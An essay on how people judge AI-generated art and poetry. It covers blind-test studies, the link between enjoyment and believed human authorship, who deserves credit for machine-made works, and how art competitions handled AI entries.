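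Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts most of this explanation but not the paper's title. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) points out that anyone who knows what to look for can easily tell the two sets of poems apart. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems have a regular beat and simple rhymes, usually in four-line stanzas. A rule based on little more than the stanza and rhyme scheme sorts about 88 per cent of the poems correctly. Therefore, only readers with the wrong idea of how ChatGPT writes find the poems indistinguishable. Two thirds of the readers were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they were judging, and nine in ten read poetry a few times a year or less.

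Davis also noticed that one of the "AI" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. A reader who correctly said that a human had written it lost a point.

Readers misjudged unsigned poems long before machines could write them. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. They praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne, who was then at the height of his reputation. If students of literature can't recognize Donne's ability from one of his sonnets, the preferences of people who rarely read poems are weak evidence of the maker's ability.

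Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 230 people whom Porter and Machery had told nothing about who wrote the poems. These readers rated each poem and then guessed whether its author was a human or an AI. For each extra point they gave a poem for overall quality, they were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it, again adjusting for differences between readers and between poems. The figure was almost the same for AI poems and human poems. High ratings were a poor sign of human authorship, because the AI poems were rated higher than the human ones.

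That may be why readers did slightly worse than chance. The AI poems were rated 1.12 points higher for quality on average. If each point raises the chance of a "human" verdict by 11.5 percentage points, readers should have called the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often than the human ones. The difference was only about 6 points (61 per cent against 55). So readers probably also noticed something that correctly suggested who wrote the poems, but their liking outweighed it. This calculation is rough because it applies a pattern found within each poem to a comparison between poems.

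A study in Czech found a similar pattern. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut existing poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write one more stanza. Each of 126 Czech speakers saw some of the AI stanzas and some of the original continuations, but never both for the same poem. They correctly guessed whether a person or the AI wrote a stanza 45.8 per cent of the time, and the more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to be right. One would expect this if readers credited the stanzas they liked to people, and liked the AI ones at least slightly more.

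Other recent results with poetry are also close to chance. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), fifty readers thought that 54 per cent of human poems and 52 per cent of AI poems were by people. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), sixteen readers thought AI poems were by people 54 per cent of the time and human poems 42.5 per cent of the time, but they made only 80 judgements of human poems, so the gap could be due to chance.

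### Why liking and believed authorship go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, any of which could be true at the same time as the others.

People may like a work more because they already believe a person made it. Experiments with labels show that such beliefs can raise or lower ratings. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, telling people that a poem was by a named poet instead of a program raised its quality rating by 0.81 points. Readers who saw no label showed a similar difference, rating poems they believed were by a person 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were by AI. If this explanation is right, the link between liking a work and believing a person made it should be strongest in people who dislike AI art, and it was. The difference was 24.8 points for those who disliked AI art most and 16.6 for those who liked it most. But the effect was still large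 in the second group, who had no apparent objection to machines.

Alternatively, people may draw a conclusion about the maker from their own enjoyment, reasoning that a picture could not have moved them unless someone with feelings had made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. Some respondents gave similar reasoning in their comments. When people mentioned beauty, emotion or creativity to explain their verdict, they judged the work to be human-made 80 per cent of the time for pictures and 90 per cent for poems. However, only 1.7 per cent of the comments on pictures mentioned such things, and far more were about hands, errors and inconsistencies. People may not know or say how much their enjoyment affects them, but the comments are weak evidence that most of them reasoned this way.

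Something a person sees in the work may also cause both liking and belief, without either influencing the other. The link was just as strong among the 4,704 people who had never seen any of the pictures before, so it doesn't seem to come from people loving famous paintings and knowing who painted them. Style may explain a little of it, since people who love old landscapes may think that all old landscapes are by people. When Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that tended to get the same verdicts, the link fell slightly, from 22 points to about 20. They could not rule out a personal impression of one particular picture, such as a feeling that somebody meant something by the empty chair in the corner. Similarly, Porter and Machery's readers may have disliked a difficult poem and suspected a machine wrote it because they could make no sense of it.

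The remaining explanation is that people like their answers to be consistent. Someone who has said that a picture was AI-generated may hesitate to name it as a favourite, and someone who has just given a poem 7 out of 7 may hesitate to say that a machine wrote it.

The order of the questions does not show which explanation is right. Alexander's readers chose a favourite after judging whether each picture was made by a person or a machine. Porter and Machery's readers rated each poem before making that judgement, but a reader can suspect a machine while reading the poem and rate it lower as a result. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Rebecca Chamberlain's team randomly varied which question came first for 65 people looking at images, and the order made no difference. People who want their answers to be consistent would produce a link between them in either order.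 Fixed effects do not help either, since they remove only what is generally true of a person or a picture, and each of these explanations concerns one person's response to one picture.

To test whether enjoying a work leads people to believe that a human made it, an experimenter would have to change their enjoyment without changing the work or telling them anything about its maker. Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from research on mood. A good mood makes people say that they are more satisfied with their lives, unless someone points out what caused the mood. So an experimenter might play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that the music could be affecting how they feel. If people treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoyment and that belief. The reminder should have little effect if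 people form the belief first and enjoy the work more because of it. However, the reminder might also change how carefully people look at the pictures.

Which explanation is right affects how much people would still like a work after learning that a machine made it. If they enjoyed *Riverside Cafe* partly because they believed in a painter, that part of their enjoyment was based on a mistake and would probably disappear. If they enjoyed it first and imagined the painter afterwards, they were responding to the picture itself and have less reason to stop liking it.

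The link may also weaken as people get used to what machines can do. Among the 63 self-described experts in AI art, the link was only 7.4 points, and the true figure could be zero. They know from experience that a generator can make a picture they love. But the group is very small, and people who knew a lot about human art showed the link as strongly as anyone.

### The Lovelace effect

When people know that a machine made a work, they can connect their liking for the work to the machine. This may or may not change what they think of the machine.

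Natale and Henrickson (2022), in *The Lovelace Effect*, use the term for cases where people perceive what a computer does as original and creative, whether or not it is. They contrast this effect with Lovelace's objection and argue that the perception depends on the setting as well as the software.

Their main example is AICAN, a program that the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal trained on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. He designed it to make pictures that fit the tradition without imitating it too closely. In 2019 a gallery in New York's Chelsea art district gave it a solo exhibition. The gallery hung the prints individually at eye level, some in wooden frames, with titles such as *Faceless Portrait of a Merchant*. An artist's statement referred to the program's "imagination", and the publicity named AICAN and Elgammal as collaborators. Elgammal said people had been slower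 to call the pictures art when he showed them at technology events.

The comparison is suggestive, but the Chelsea gallery and the technology fair drew different visitors, who may have seen different pictures. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* reports that people rated identical drawings as more creative when they had also watched the drawing process, and more creative still when they could see the robot at work. The robot's appearance made little difference. People can therefore come to see a machine as more creative without any change in its drawings.

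Natale and Henrickson quote Elgammal and his co-author Marian Mazzone as saying that the response to AICAN's pictures was overwhelmingly positive among viewers who did not know that AI had generated them. This evidence does not involve the Lovelace effect, because those viewers can't have perceived a computer as creative. If they thought about the maker, they presumably imagined a painter, as most of Alexander's readers did with their favourites.

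### Does seeing AI art change what people think of AI?

Psychologists call the extent to which people attribute a mind to something *mind perception*, and they usually divide it into two parts. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, act on plans and follow moral norms. *Experience* is the capacity to feel emotions, have a personality and be conscious. People tend to think that making art requires a lot of both, and that AI has little of either. A person who sees a machine make art might resolve this conflict by deciding that the machine has more of a mind than they had thought.

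Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, tested whether this happens. They randomly divided 470 Americans into three groups. Two groups saw one of three Midjourney pictures: a woman in a street, a river in fields, or a castle in the clouds. The researchers told one of these groups that AI had made the picture, and the other that it was by Mika J. Baker, an artist they had invented. The third group saw no picture. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

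| Average rating | Told that AI made it | Told that Baker made it | Saw no picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of the picture | 4.32 | 4.93 | – |
| AI has agency | 2.70 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| AI has experience | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| AI should count as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Positive view of careers in art | 5.63 | 5.89 | 5.47 |

The AI label lowered appreciation, as it usually does. But seeing one AI picture of a castle made no significant difference to how much agency or experience people thought AI had, or to whether they accepted it as an artist. Average ratings for experience were close to the lowest possible score, so most people denied that AI can feel anything.

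The result does not rule out a small effect. People who saw an AI-labelled picture accepted AI as an artist slightly more than people who saw nothing, by 0.29 points, and the data are compatible with anything from about no difference to an increase of 0.6. One picture may also be too little to change people's minds, and Malecki and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may be necessary.

Malecki and colleagues found that, among people who knew AI had made the picture, those who appreciated it more were also more willing to call AI an artist (a correlation of 0.49). Appreciation had a much weaker link with ascribing experience to AI (0.18) and essentially none with ascribing agency (0.05). They infer that AI art may change people's minds only if they like it. That could be true, but people who were already willing to accept AI as an artist may have been more generous to its picture. To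 find out, an experimenter could randomly assign people to see good or bad pictures, all labeled as AI-made.

People who believed that Mika J. Baker had made the Midjourney pictures liked them more, but how much they liked them was almost unrelated to whether they accepted AI as an artist (0.07). This makes sense because, as far as they knew, AI had nothing to do with the pictures. They also had a more positive view of careers in art than people who had seen no picture. Malecki and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but if it holds up, seeing AI-generated work credited to Baker improved people's opinion of human artists.

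This is probably what happens in most blind tests. Most of the library visitors who wanted to take Ines's ferry picture home were probably admiring some unknown local painter. Their choice shows that they liked the picture, but they could not accept the machine until the librarian put up her card.

### Art without an artist

People can accept a work as art and still refuse to call the machine that made it an artist. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022) asked about these two judgments separately in two experiments, with 511 Americans in the final analysis. Each person read a short story about a painting. The painter was either a human or a robot with AI that could make decisions autonomously, and either decided to create a piece of art or knocked over some paint while cleaning the studio. The result looked like an abstract painting in one experiment and a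 fairly realistic local landscape in the other. People then said how far they agreed that the painting was art and that an artist had made it.

Participants were almost as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's. The difference was small for the abstract painting (0.33 standard deviations) and not significant for the landscape (0.09). But they were much less willing to say that an artist had made the robot's painting, by about 1.2 standard deviations in both experiments. With a gap that large, if one person who read about the human and one who read about the robot were chosen at random, the first would agree more strongly that an artist had made the painting about 80 per cent of the time.

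Beliefs about the painter's mind seem to explain part of this. People were more likely to call the painter an artist if they thought it wanted and intended to make a painting and believed it was making one. These beliefs mattered less to whether they called the painting art. People were reluctant to attribute such mental states to the robot. In the abstract painting experiment, the story explicitly said that the robot "decides to create a piece of art", yet on average people did not clearly agree that it had intended to make one.

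Nobody in these experiments saw a painting, so the answers show how people use the words "art" and "artist", not how they would react to a real robot's landscape. Viewers who dislike the landscape might be less willing to call it art. The robot was also more independent than an image generator that produces a picture only when someone types a request, so people would probably be even less inclined to call the generator an artist.

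It is less clear whether people need to see a mind in a machine before they call it creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) cites a survey in which people rated artificial agents low on both agency and creativity, and those who rated them higher on one tended to rate them higher on the other. But the paper notes that most Americans do not believe AI is conscious, so at least some of the people who call AI creative may not be imagining a mind behind the work.

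Calling something art may imply little about its maker. People were less willing to call a painting art when it came from accidentally spilled paint, but they still agreed to some extent that the landscape was art. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes later experiments by Mikalonytė and Kneer in which people sometimes called an object art even when nobody had intended to make it, or when they did not consider its maker an artist. People can therefore call a robot's work art without thinking the robot is intelligent.

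## Whose abilities does a successful machine artwork show?

When the library visitors argued over who deserved credit for the ferry picture, they were also arguing about what the picture was evidence of. A good picture suggests that someone or something was good at making it. But if the skill lay mostly in choosing the best of two hundred results, the picture is stronger evidence of Ines's ability than of the program's.

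### Who decides what

The auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* in October 2018 for $432,500, over forty times its estimate, and advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists the people who contributed to it. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, chose the image, printed it, put it up for sale and kept all the money. Obvious made the image with a generative adversarial network, in which one part of a program learns to make pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow invented this kind of network, and three other researchers developed the version that Obvious used. Robbie Barrat, then nineteen, had posted code for making Renaissance-style pictures with that version, and Obvious apparently reused his code with few changes.

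| Contributor | What they decide | *Edmond de Belamy* | The ferry picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source artists | The styles and subjects the program can learn from | Painters whose work was on the website WikiArt | Painters of harbours, among many others |
| Engineers | How the program learns, and from which works | Goodfellow, the other researchers and Barrat | The generator's developers |
| Prompter | What to ask for | Nobody, since the program took no written requests | Ines |
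| Selector | Which result other people see | Obvious | Ines |
| Machine | Whatever the others left open | The features of the face | The dull green of the hull |

The source artists made many decisions about their own paintings but none about these two pictures. It is debatable whether the machine "decides" anything. But Ines did not ask for a green hull, and no engineer chose one, so a full account of the picture has to include what the program did.

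### How much selection can do

People easily underestimate selection because they never see the rejected pictures. Suppose that one in twenty of a generator's pictures would pass as human work. A single picture then has a 95 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that a hundred pictures all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.6 per cent. The chance that at least one passes is:

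1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

So someone who generates a hundred pictures has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one that passes, even though the machine hasn't improved. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the generator keeps producing near-copies, extra attempts help less.

The person also has to find a picture that passes. Suppose 5 per cent of the generator's pictures would pass, and a selector approves 90 per cent of those and mistakenly approves 10 per cent of the rest. From a hundred pictures, she will approve about 4.5 that would pass and 9.5 that would not. If she exhibits one of the approved pictures at random, it has about a 32 per cent chance of passing, more than six times the generator's own rate. The whole improvement comes from her judgement, because a picture picked at random from the generator's output would have a 5 per cent chance however many pictures it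 made.

In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) measured the effect of selecting among machine-written poems. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several poems from each opening. For one group of readers, they agreed on the best poem from each opening, and for another group they drew one at random. Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, each with one human poem and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for correctly saying which was which.

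When the researchers had picked the machine poems, readers judged 5.37 pairs out of ten correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing. With random machine poems they judged 6.55 correctly, which is significantly better. Selection cut their sensitivity (d' in signal detection theory) from about 0.56 to 0.13. The same model wrote both sets of poems, so the difference was due to the researchers' taste. The results support the claim in the paper's subtitle, that people cannot tell AI poetry from human poetry, only for poems that people had picked. In a separate test of preference, readers still favored the human poems, choosing them 6.2 times out of ten against the picked poems and 6.7 times against the random ones.

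Selection has limits, however. Choosing one picture from two hundred settles no more than eight yes-or-no answers, which can distinguish 256 possibilities. A picture of a ferry in fog has far more than eight details that could have gone wrong. Ines's choice therefore explains why visitors saw this ferry and not a worse one, but not how the generator could draw a ferry at all. If it had scattered coloured dots at random, she could have looked through its pictures for the rest of her life without finding a ferry.

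Newer models also need less help. Porter and Machery's readers could not identify ChatGPT's poems even though nobody had picked out the best ones. Marklová and colleagues put little effort into prompting or selection because they wanted the kind of verse they expected to fill online platforms, and their readers did no better. By contrast, the model in *Creating a digital poet* received expert feedback on its poems in a seven-month workshop, and a commercial publisher then released a collection of its work. Its readers' near-chance scores are not evidence that the workshop helped, since readers do no better with poems nobody has worked on. Comparing poems from before and after the workshop would show the human contribution more clearly.

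### What the source artists supply

Even when no person selects the machine's output, the people whose work it learned from still contribute to it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a famous living or recent author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same instructions: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of what happened in a real passage by that author.

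Chakrabarty and colleagues then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of thirty living authors, making a separate version for each author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They left out the passages that the test asked people to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

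| Readers | Question | Chose AI that had only instructions | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for AI given only instructions are calculated from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than they were. For example, general readers judging style chose the AI passage about 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 16.65.

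The trained writers clearly preferred the human passages at first, then preferred the machine's, and the main change was that the model had been fine-tuned on the author's books. That suggests the authors contributed a great deal to its success. But the experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the particular author. Training on any good fiction might have rid the model of its clichés. If a model trained on Rushdie imitated Han Kang almost as well as one trained on Han Kang, the benefit would come from literature in general. The human writers also had only twenty sample passages, plus whatever they had already read, while each fine-tuned model had everything the author had published.

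Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the model's output for verbatim copying and found little overlap in wording with the original passages, so the model was not simply repeating stored text. They still distinguish it from a human imitator, arguing that "humans read; AI systems copy", meaning that developers must copy the books to train the model. That matters for copyright, but it doesn't settle who has the ability. Someone who writes a convincing new page in Rushdie's style has a real skill, however he acquired it, though he did not invent the style. The same division seems fair for the fine-tuned model. Rushdie gets the credit for the style, and the original passage supplied the events, but the model shows some ability in fitting one to the other.

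### Harold Cohen and AARON

Cohen was both the artist and the engineer behind AARON, the drawing program that Boden said had passed her test. In *Forty-Five Years Later…*, he recalled wondering in his thirties whether he could find rules by which paintings could virtually "paint themselves". *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994) describes about twenty years of writing such rules.

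Many of the rules were about bodies. Cohen measured points on the skeleton from large medical illustrations so that AARON could pose a figure in three dimensions before drawing it. He then had to write rules to determine which body parts hide others. In a simplified example, the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow, and the elbow is closer than the shoulder. If the wrist is also to the right of the left shoulder in the picture, and no higher than the right shoulder, the arm must be in front of the torso. AARON then draws the arm first and fits the torso around it.

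Harold Cohen struggled for years to program AARON to use colour because he could not put into words how he chose it himself. He made progress when he remembered what he had long told his students, that how light or dark a colour is matters more than its hue. Once AARON had rules for brightness, it became what he called a "modestly able colorist", and he began using its colour schemes as sketches for canvases he painted by hand.

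A visitor who admired AARON's colours was mostly admiring Cohen's knowledge of painting. Cohen did not choose the pose or colours of each picture, and the program could produce endless new pictures without him. He thought its early drawings looked freehand because the program used what it had already drawn to determine how to continue. But by his account, AARON gained new abilities only after he had spent months or years working out how to program them. The improvement in its pictures over two decades is therefore better evidence that Cohen was learning than that the program was.

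Cohen thought AARON proved that machines can do some things we had assumed required thought, and that would still require thought in a person. He did not think it proved that machines can think or be creative. That seems right, and it makes a good drawing weaker evidence of thinking than it was before AARON. An image generator is harder to assess because no engineer wrote it a rule about wrists. It learned how arms cross bodies from other people's pictures, so less of the credit goes to its engineers and more to the artists who made those pictures, and perhaps to the machine.

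### Tool or agent

People assign credit for AI art without studying how the programs work. In their first study, Epstein and colleagues told people a story based on the *Edmond de Belamy* case and asked how responsible each contributor was for the result. People who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible. In a second study, with about 320 people, some read a version of the story in which an artist used AI as a tool, while others read a version in which the AI was an artist that acted for itself.

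People who read about the AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who used the AI. When they divided $400,000 among the humans involved, as either a prize or a fine, the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. In an interview with The Tech (2025), Epstein warned that calling a program an artist takes credit away from human artists and benefits the people who built the technology.

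In both versions, people thought the artist was the most accountable, followed by the curator who selected the picture, the technologist, and finally the crowd whose work supplied the training images. Chakrabarty's results suggest that the source artists may deserve a higher rank, at least when a model has been trained closely on one artist's work.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in more than tone, because the AI artist also took more independent actions. It is reasonable to give more credit to a contributor that does more. But for most real pictures, the public has only a press release to judge by. Christie's had an obvious reason to describe a portrait as the work of an algorithm, and a buyer who credited the machine because of that description had learned nothing about how it worked.

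### Hertzmann on people and Chiang on choices

In *Can Computers Create Art?*, Hertzmann (2018) argues that computers do not make art and that people using computers do. He first compares AI art to photography, which once seemed to make pictures without an artist, until people came to see how much the photographer controlled. He thought the same was true of AI art in 2018, when artists chose the inputs, adjusted the settings, often changed the code, and ran the program repeatedly before selecting a result. This describes how people worked then well, but it doesn't fit someone today who types one sentence and keeps the first picture.

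Hertzmann's other reason is that art is, in his view, a social act, like giving a present, and people do not have that kind of relationship with computers. This reason does not depend on how much work the person does. A computer could draw better than anyone alive and still not be an artist by his definition. He told Bauman (2026), in *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, that his dog is more of a person than any computer and could be an artist if she cared about such things. His view may explain why people refuse to recognise machines as artists, but it does not show that the machines lack ability, and he agrees that much of what artists do can be automated.

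Others are more willing to credit the machine. *Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) argues that calling an AI an author or co-author would help people appreciate the work, and would do no harm as long as people remained morally responsible for it. *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022) compares an AI to a photographer who picks a few possibilities from many, but also considers that the AI may be only a sophisticated camera. The comparison with a photographer needs some account of why the AI picks what it does, because a kaleidoscope also produces one pattern out of many and nobody credits it with skill at choosing patterns.

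In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) emphasizes the choices that go into a work. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. He thinks it does so either by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. He does not rule out art made with a generator. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images, repeatedly revising his requests, to get twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang thinks someone who works with that much control can deserve to be called an artist.

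This is a good argument against giving the prompter credit for the whole work, but it is less convincing as a reason to say the result is not art, because some human artists also leave most of the details to others. Hertzmann mentions Sol LeWitt, who gets the credit for his wall drawings even though they are lists of instructions that other people still carry out after his death. The number of choices is also a poor guide to their quality, since a bad novelist makes as many as a good one. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Wong (2024) replied that AI art is real art, though not revolutionary.

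One objection to Chiang is that human writers also learn from other people's books. He answers that a language model does not use language, because it has no intention to communicate. He compares someone who writes with AI to a student who hands in a five-page quotation as her essay, and says that rewording the quotation until nobody could trace it would change nothing. But the comparison works only if the model's text is a disguised version of a particular passage, and the low overlap in Chakrabarty's experiment is some evidence that it is not. Chiang may be right about intention, but that affects whether the text communicates anything, not how much skill went into it.

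Human artists also get help with selection. An editor may cut a third of a novel, and we still treat the book as evidence of the novelist's talent. That is usually fair, because an editor can only cut and improve what the novelist has written, and the novelist has already thrown out many worse sentences. If an editor had instead picked one good page from a hundred thousand bad ones, we would admire the editor. A machine's work can therefore be evidence of its ability even if people helped, depending on how good the work was before they did.

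### When the machine does the choosing

This calculation changes when a system selects its own work. If a second program had made the selection that raised the rate of passing pictures from 5 to 32 per cent, and no person had seen the pictures until it finished, the system's own pass rate would be 32 per cent. Counting its rejected pictures against it would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to judge a painter by canvases she had painted over.

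Chakrabarty's experiment suggests how a program might do some of this. When models worked from instructions alone, the trained writers tended to dislike passages that Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, confidently identified as machine-written. A system could therefore write many passages and release the one Pangram rated least likely to be machine-written. But it would have few to choose from, because Pangram flagged 97 per cent of these passages. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3 per cent, and its scores were no longer much of a guide to what readers would dislike. An automatic critic helps only while its judgements match the audience's, but in Haverals and Martin's experiment an author's name influenced AI judges much more than it influenced people.

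Hertzmann told Bauman that Botto, an art system that Mario Klingemann set up, has more autonomy than a program whose programmer runs it and picks the results, but that it is still Klingemann's system. Botto takes feedback from people and cannot decide to stop using their input and work another way. In that respect he thinks it is very like Electric Sheep, a program from the 1990s whose abstract animations evolved in response to its users' votes. When a system learns from people's votes what to keep, its work partly reflects their taste.

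Human artists get much of their taste from other people too, so this alone does not mean that the system has none. It would help to know how well the system applies what it has learned to new work. Suppose Ines's generator chose one of its two hundred ferry pictures, and the library hung it beside Ines's favourite and a third picked at random. If visitors liked the generator's choice about as much as Ines's, and both much more than the random one, the generator would have shown some of the judgement previously credited to her. If they liked its choice no more than the random one, its self-criticism would not have improved the result.

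## How do prizes, galleries and the law decide whether to accept machine work?

A prize jury, a curator or a copyright official can give a picture a status that other people have to take into account, whereas a library visitor can only like it or not. They also tend to learn how the work was made, either before they decide or soon afterwards, when somebody complains. Their decisions are therefore the best place to look for recognition of machine work, as opposed to people liking it or mistaking it for human work. But a prize can honour the picture, the person who entered it or the program that generated it, and juries rarely say which they meant.

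### Art as a standing that people grant

According to the institutional theory of art, a thing is art because people have given it a certain status, which nobody could discover just by looking at it. The theory draws on a 1964 essay by the American philosopher Arthur Danto about Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, plywood copies of supermarket cartons for soap pads. Because the copies looked almost exactly like the cartons, Danto concluded that they were art because of a background of art history and theory, which he called the artworld. In 1974 the philosopher George Dickie turned this idea into a definition. He proposed that a work of art is an artefact that somebody acting on behalf of the artworld has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. One person, usually the artist, is enough. Dickie tried the definition on paintings by Betsy, a chimpanzee at the Baltimore Zoo. He thought they would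 not be art in a natural history museum but would be art in an art museum, and that they would then be the art of whoever had exhibited them, not Betsy's.

In *Art Worlds* (1982), the sociologist Howard Becker described art as the product of many people who work together under shared conventions, including those who make the paint, hang the pictures and write the reviews. By convention, some of these people count as artists and the rest as support staff, but this can change. Sound engineers, for example, began as technicians, and some came to count as artists as recording grew more elaborate. There are also many art worlds, so a camera club and an art school may disagree about who counts as an artist.

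On Dickie's definition, Ines could have made her ferry picture art by offering it as art, and the library committee's refusal decided only whether it stayed on the wall. That makes the status of art rather easy to get. The philosopher Richard Wollheim asked whether the people who confer this status have good reasons. If they do, those reasons already explain what is special about the work, and conferring the status adds little. Without good reasons, it is hard to see why anyone else should care. The same question applies to a prize for a machine-made picture, because we can learn little about the machine from the prize until we know why the jury awarded it.

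### Winners whose methods came out later

In August 2022 the game designer Jason Allen won the digital arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with Midjourney. The two judges did not know that he had used AI, but he does not seem to have broken any rule, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*. The fair defined digital art as work that uses digital technology in its creation or presentation, which covers both Midjourney and Photoshop. Both judges later said that they would have given him first prize even if they had known. If so, they accepted the picture as AI-made work, though they also had a motive to defend their choice. Allen kept the prize. He maintains that he was open about the AI from the beginning, but the magazine reports that the fair changed its rules the next year to require entrants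 to disclose its use.

In 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition with an AI-generated picture of two women, in the style of an old black-and-white portrait. He refused the award, saying that he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI pictures and that such pictures should not compete with photographs. He thought his picture belonged to a different medium, which he calls promptography, but he did not think a machine deserved the credit for it. The organisers said that he had told them about the AI before they announced the winners, and that they had gone ahead because the category welcomed experimental work.

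In July 2026 the organisers of two Chinese competitions withdrew prizes in the same week. A picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench had won first prize in a public photography contest in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, before people online noticed that the writing on the workers' vests was gibberish. The city's federation of literary and art circles confirmed that the picture was AI-generated, revoked the award, suspended the contest and admitted to shortcomings in its oversight and judging standards, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). When reporters showed the picture to someone at the photographers' association that ran the contest, that person said it really did look too fake, the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reports. The judges can hardly have looked closely, so their verdict is poor evidence that the picture could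 pass a careful inspection.

The other case was a piece of calligraphy that had won second prize in Dongguan, in southern China. Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*, reports that viewers became suspicious because the characters were unusually uniform and the punctuation marks were all identical. The organisers confirmed that AI had generated it and removed it from the prize list. People value calligraphy partly as the trace of a hand moving a brush, so an AI-generated image of calligraphy, however handsome, lacks something the competition existed to reward.

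That summer, a picture of a ram won the "Neon Lights" category of the Maryland State Fair's photography contest, and with it an $11 prize. The category allowed "embellished" pictures (Bensimon, 2026, *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest*), but a Baltimore photographer was still outraged. Wriston (2026), in *An open letter to the Board of Directors*, wrote that the picture seemed to have come from a text prompt and not a camera, that it broke the contest's rules, and that entrants deserved to know whether the judges had realised. The picture counts as an embellished photograph only if the winner started with a photograph, and nobody can tell that from the picture alone. The fair responded with new rules on generative AI.

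In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of a colour photography contest. It shows a flamingo that looks headless because it is scratching its belly with its beak. CNN's *An 'unreal' flamingo image won an AI award* reports that the judges came from Christie's, the art publisher Phaidon and the Centre Pompidou. They gave the photograph third place, but the organisers disqualified it when Astray told them it was real.

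### Breaking a rule and being bad

| Winning entry | Did the judges know how the entrant had made it? | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, Colorado, 2022 | No | He kept the prize | No rule against AI |
| Eldagsen, Sony, 2023 | The organisers knew before the announcement | He refused the prize | He thought AI pictures should not compete with photographs |
| Astray's flamingo, 2024 | No | Organisers disqualified it | It was a photograph in an AI category |
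| Sanitation workers, Hohhot, 2026 | Apparently not | Organisers revoked the prize | It was not a photograph of a real scene |
| Calligraphy, Dongguan, 2026 | Apparently not | Organisers revoked the prize | AI had generated it |
| Ram, Maryland, 2026 | Unclear | New rules on AI followed | The category allowed "embellished" pictures |

None of the reasons in the last column is that the picture was worse than the judges had thought. The organisers who disqualified the flamingo picture because it was a photograph were not expressing a low opinion of photography. Li quotes a Beijing photographer, surnamed Xia, who thinks that some AI-generated works have artistic value but that competitions should judge them under separate rules.

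Organisers and their critics can also agree that an entry broke the rules but disagree about which rule. The US National Wildlife Federation disqualified the winning picture of an owl from its 2026 garden photography contest after a public outcry, but PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026) reports that the federation and the photographers who complained gave different accounts of what was wrong with it. Compton's *Fairgoers accuse some winning Kentucky State Fair photography entries of using AI* reports that the fair's rules required an entry to be the entrant's "original work" and did not mention AI. A volunteer judge at a state fair therefore has one afternoon to decide whether a generated picture is the entrant's original work, which is the same dispute over who deserves credit.

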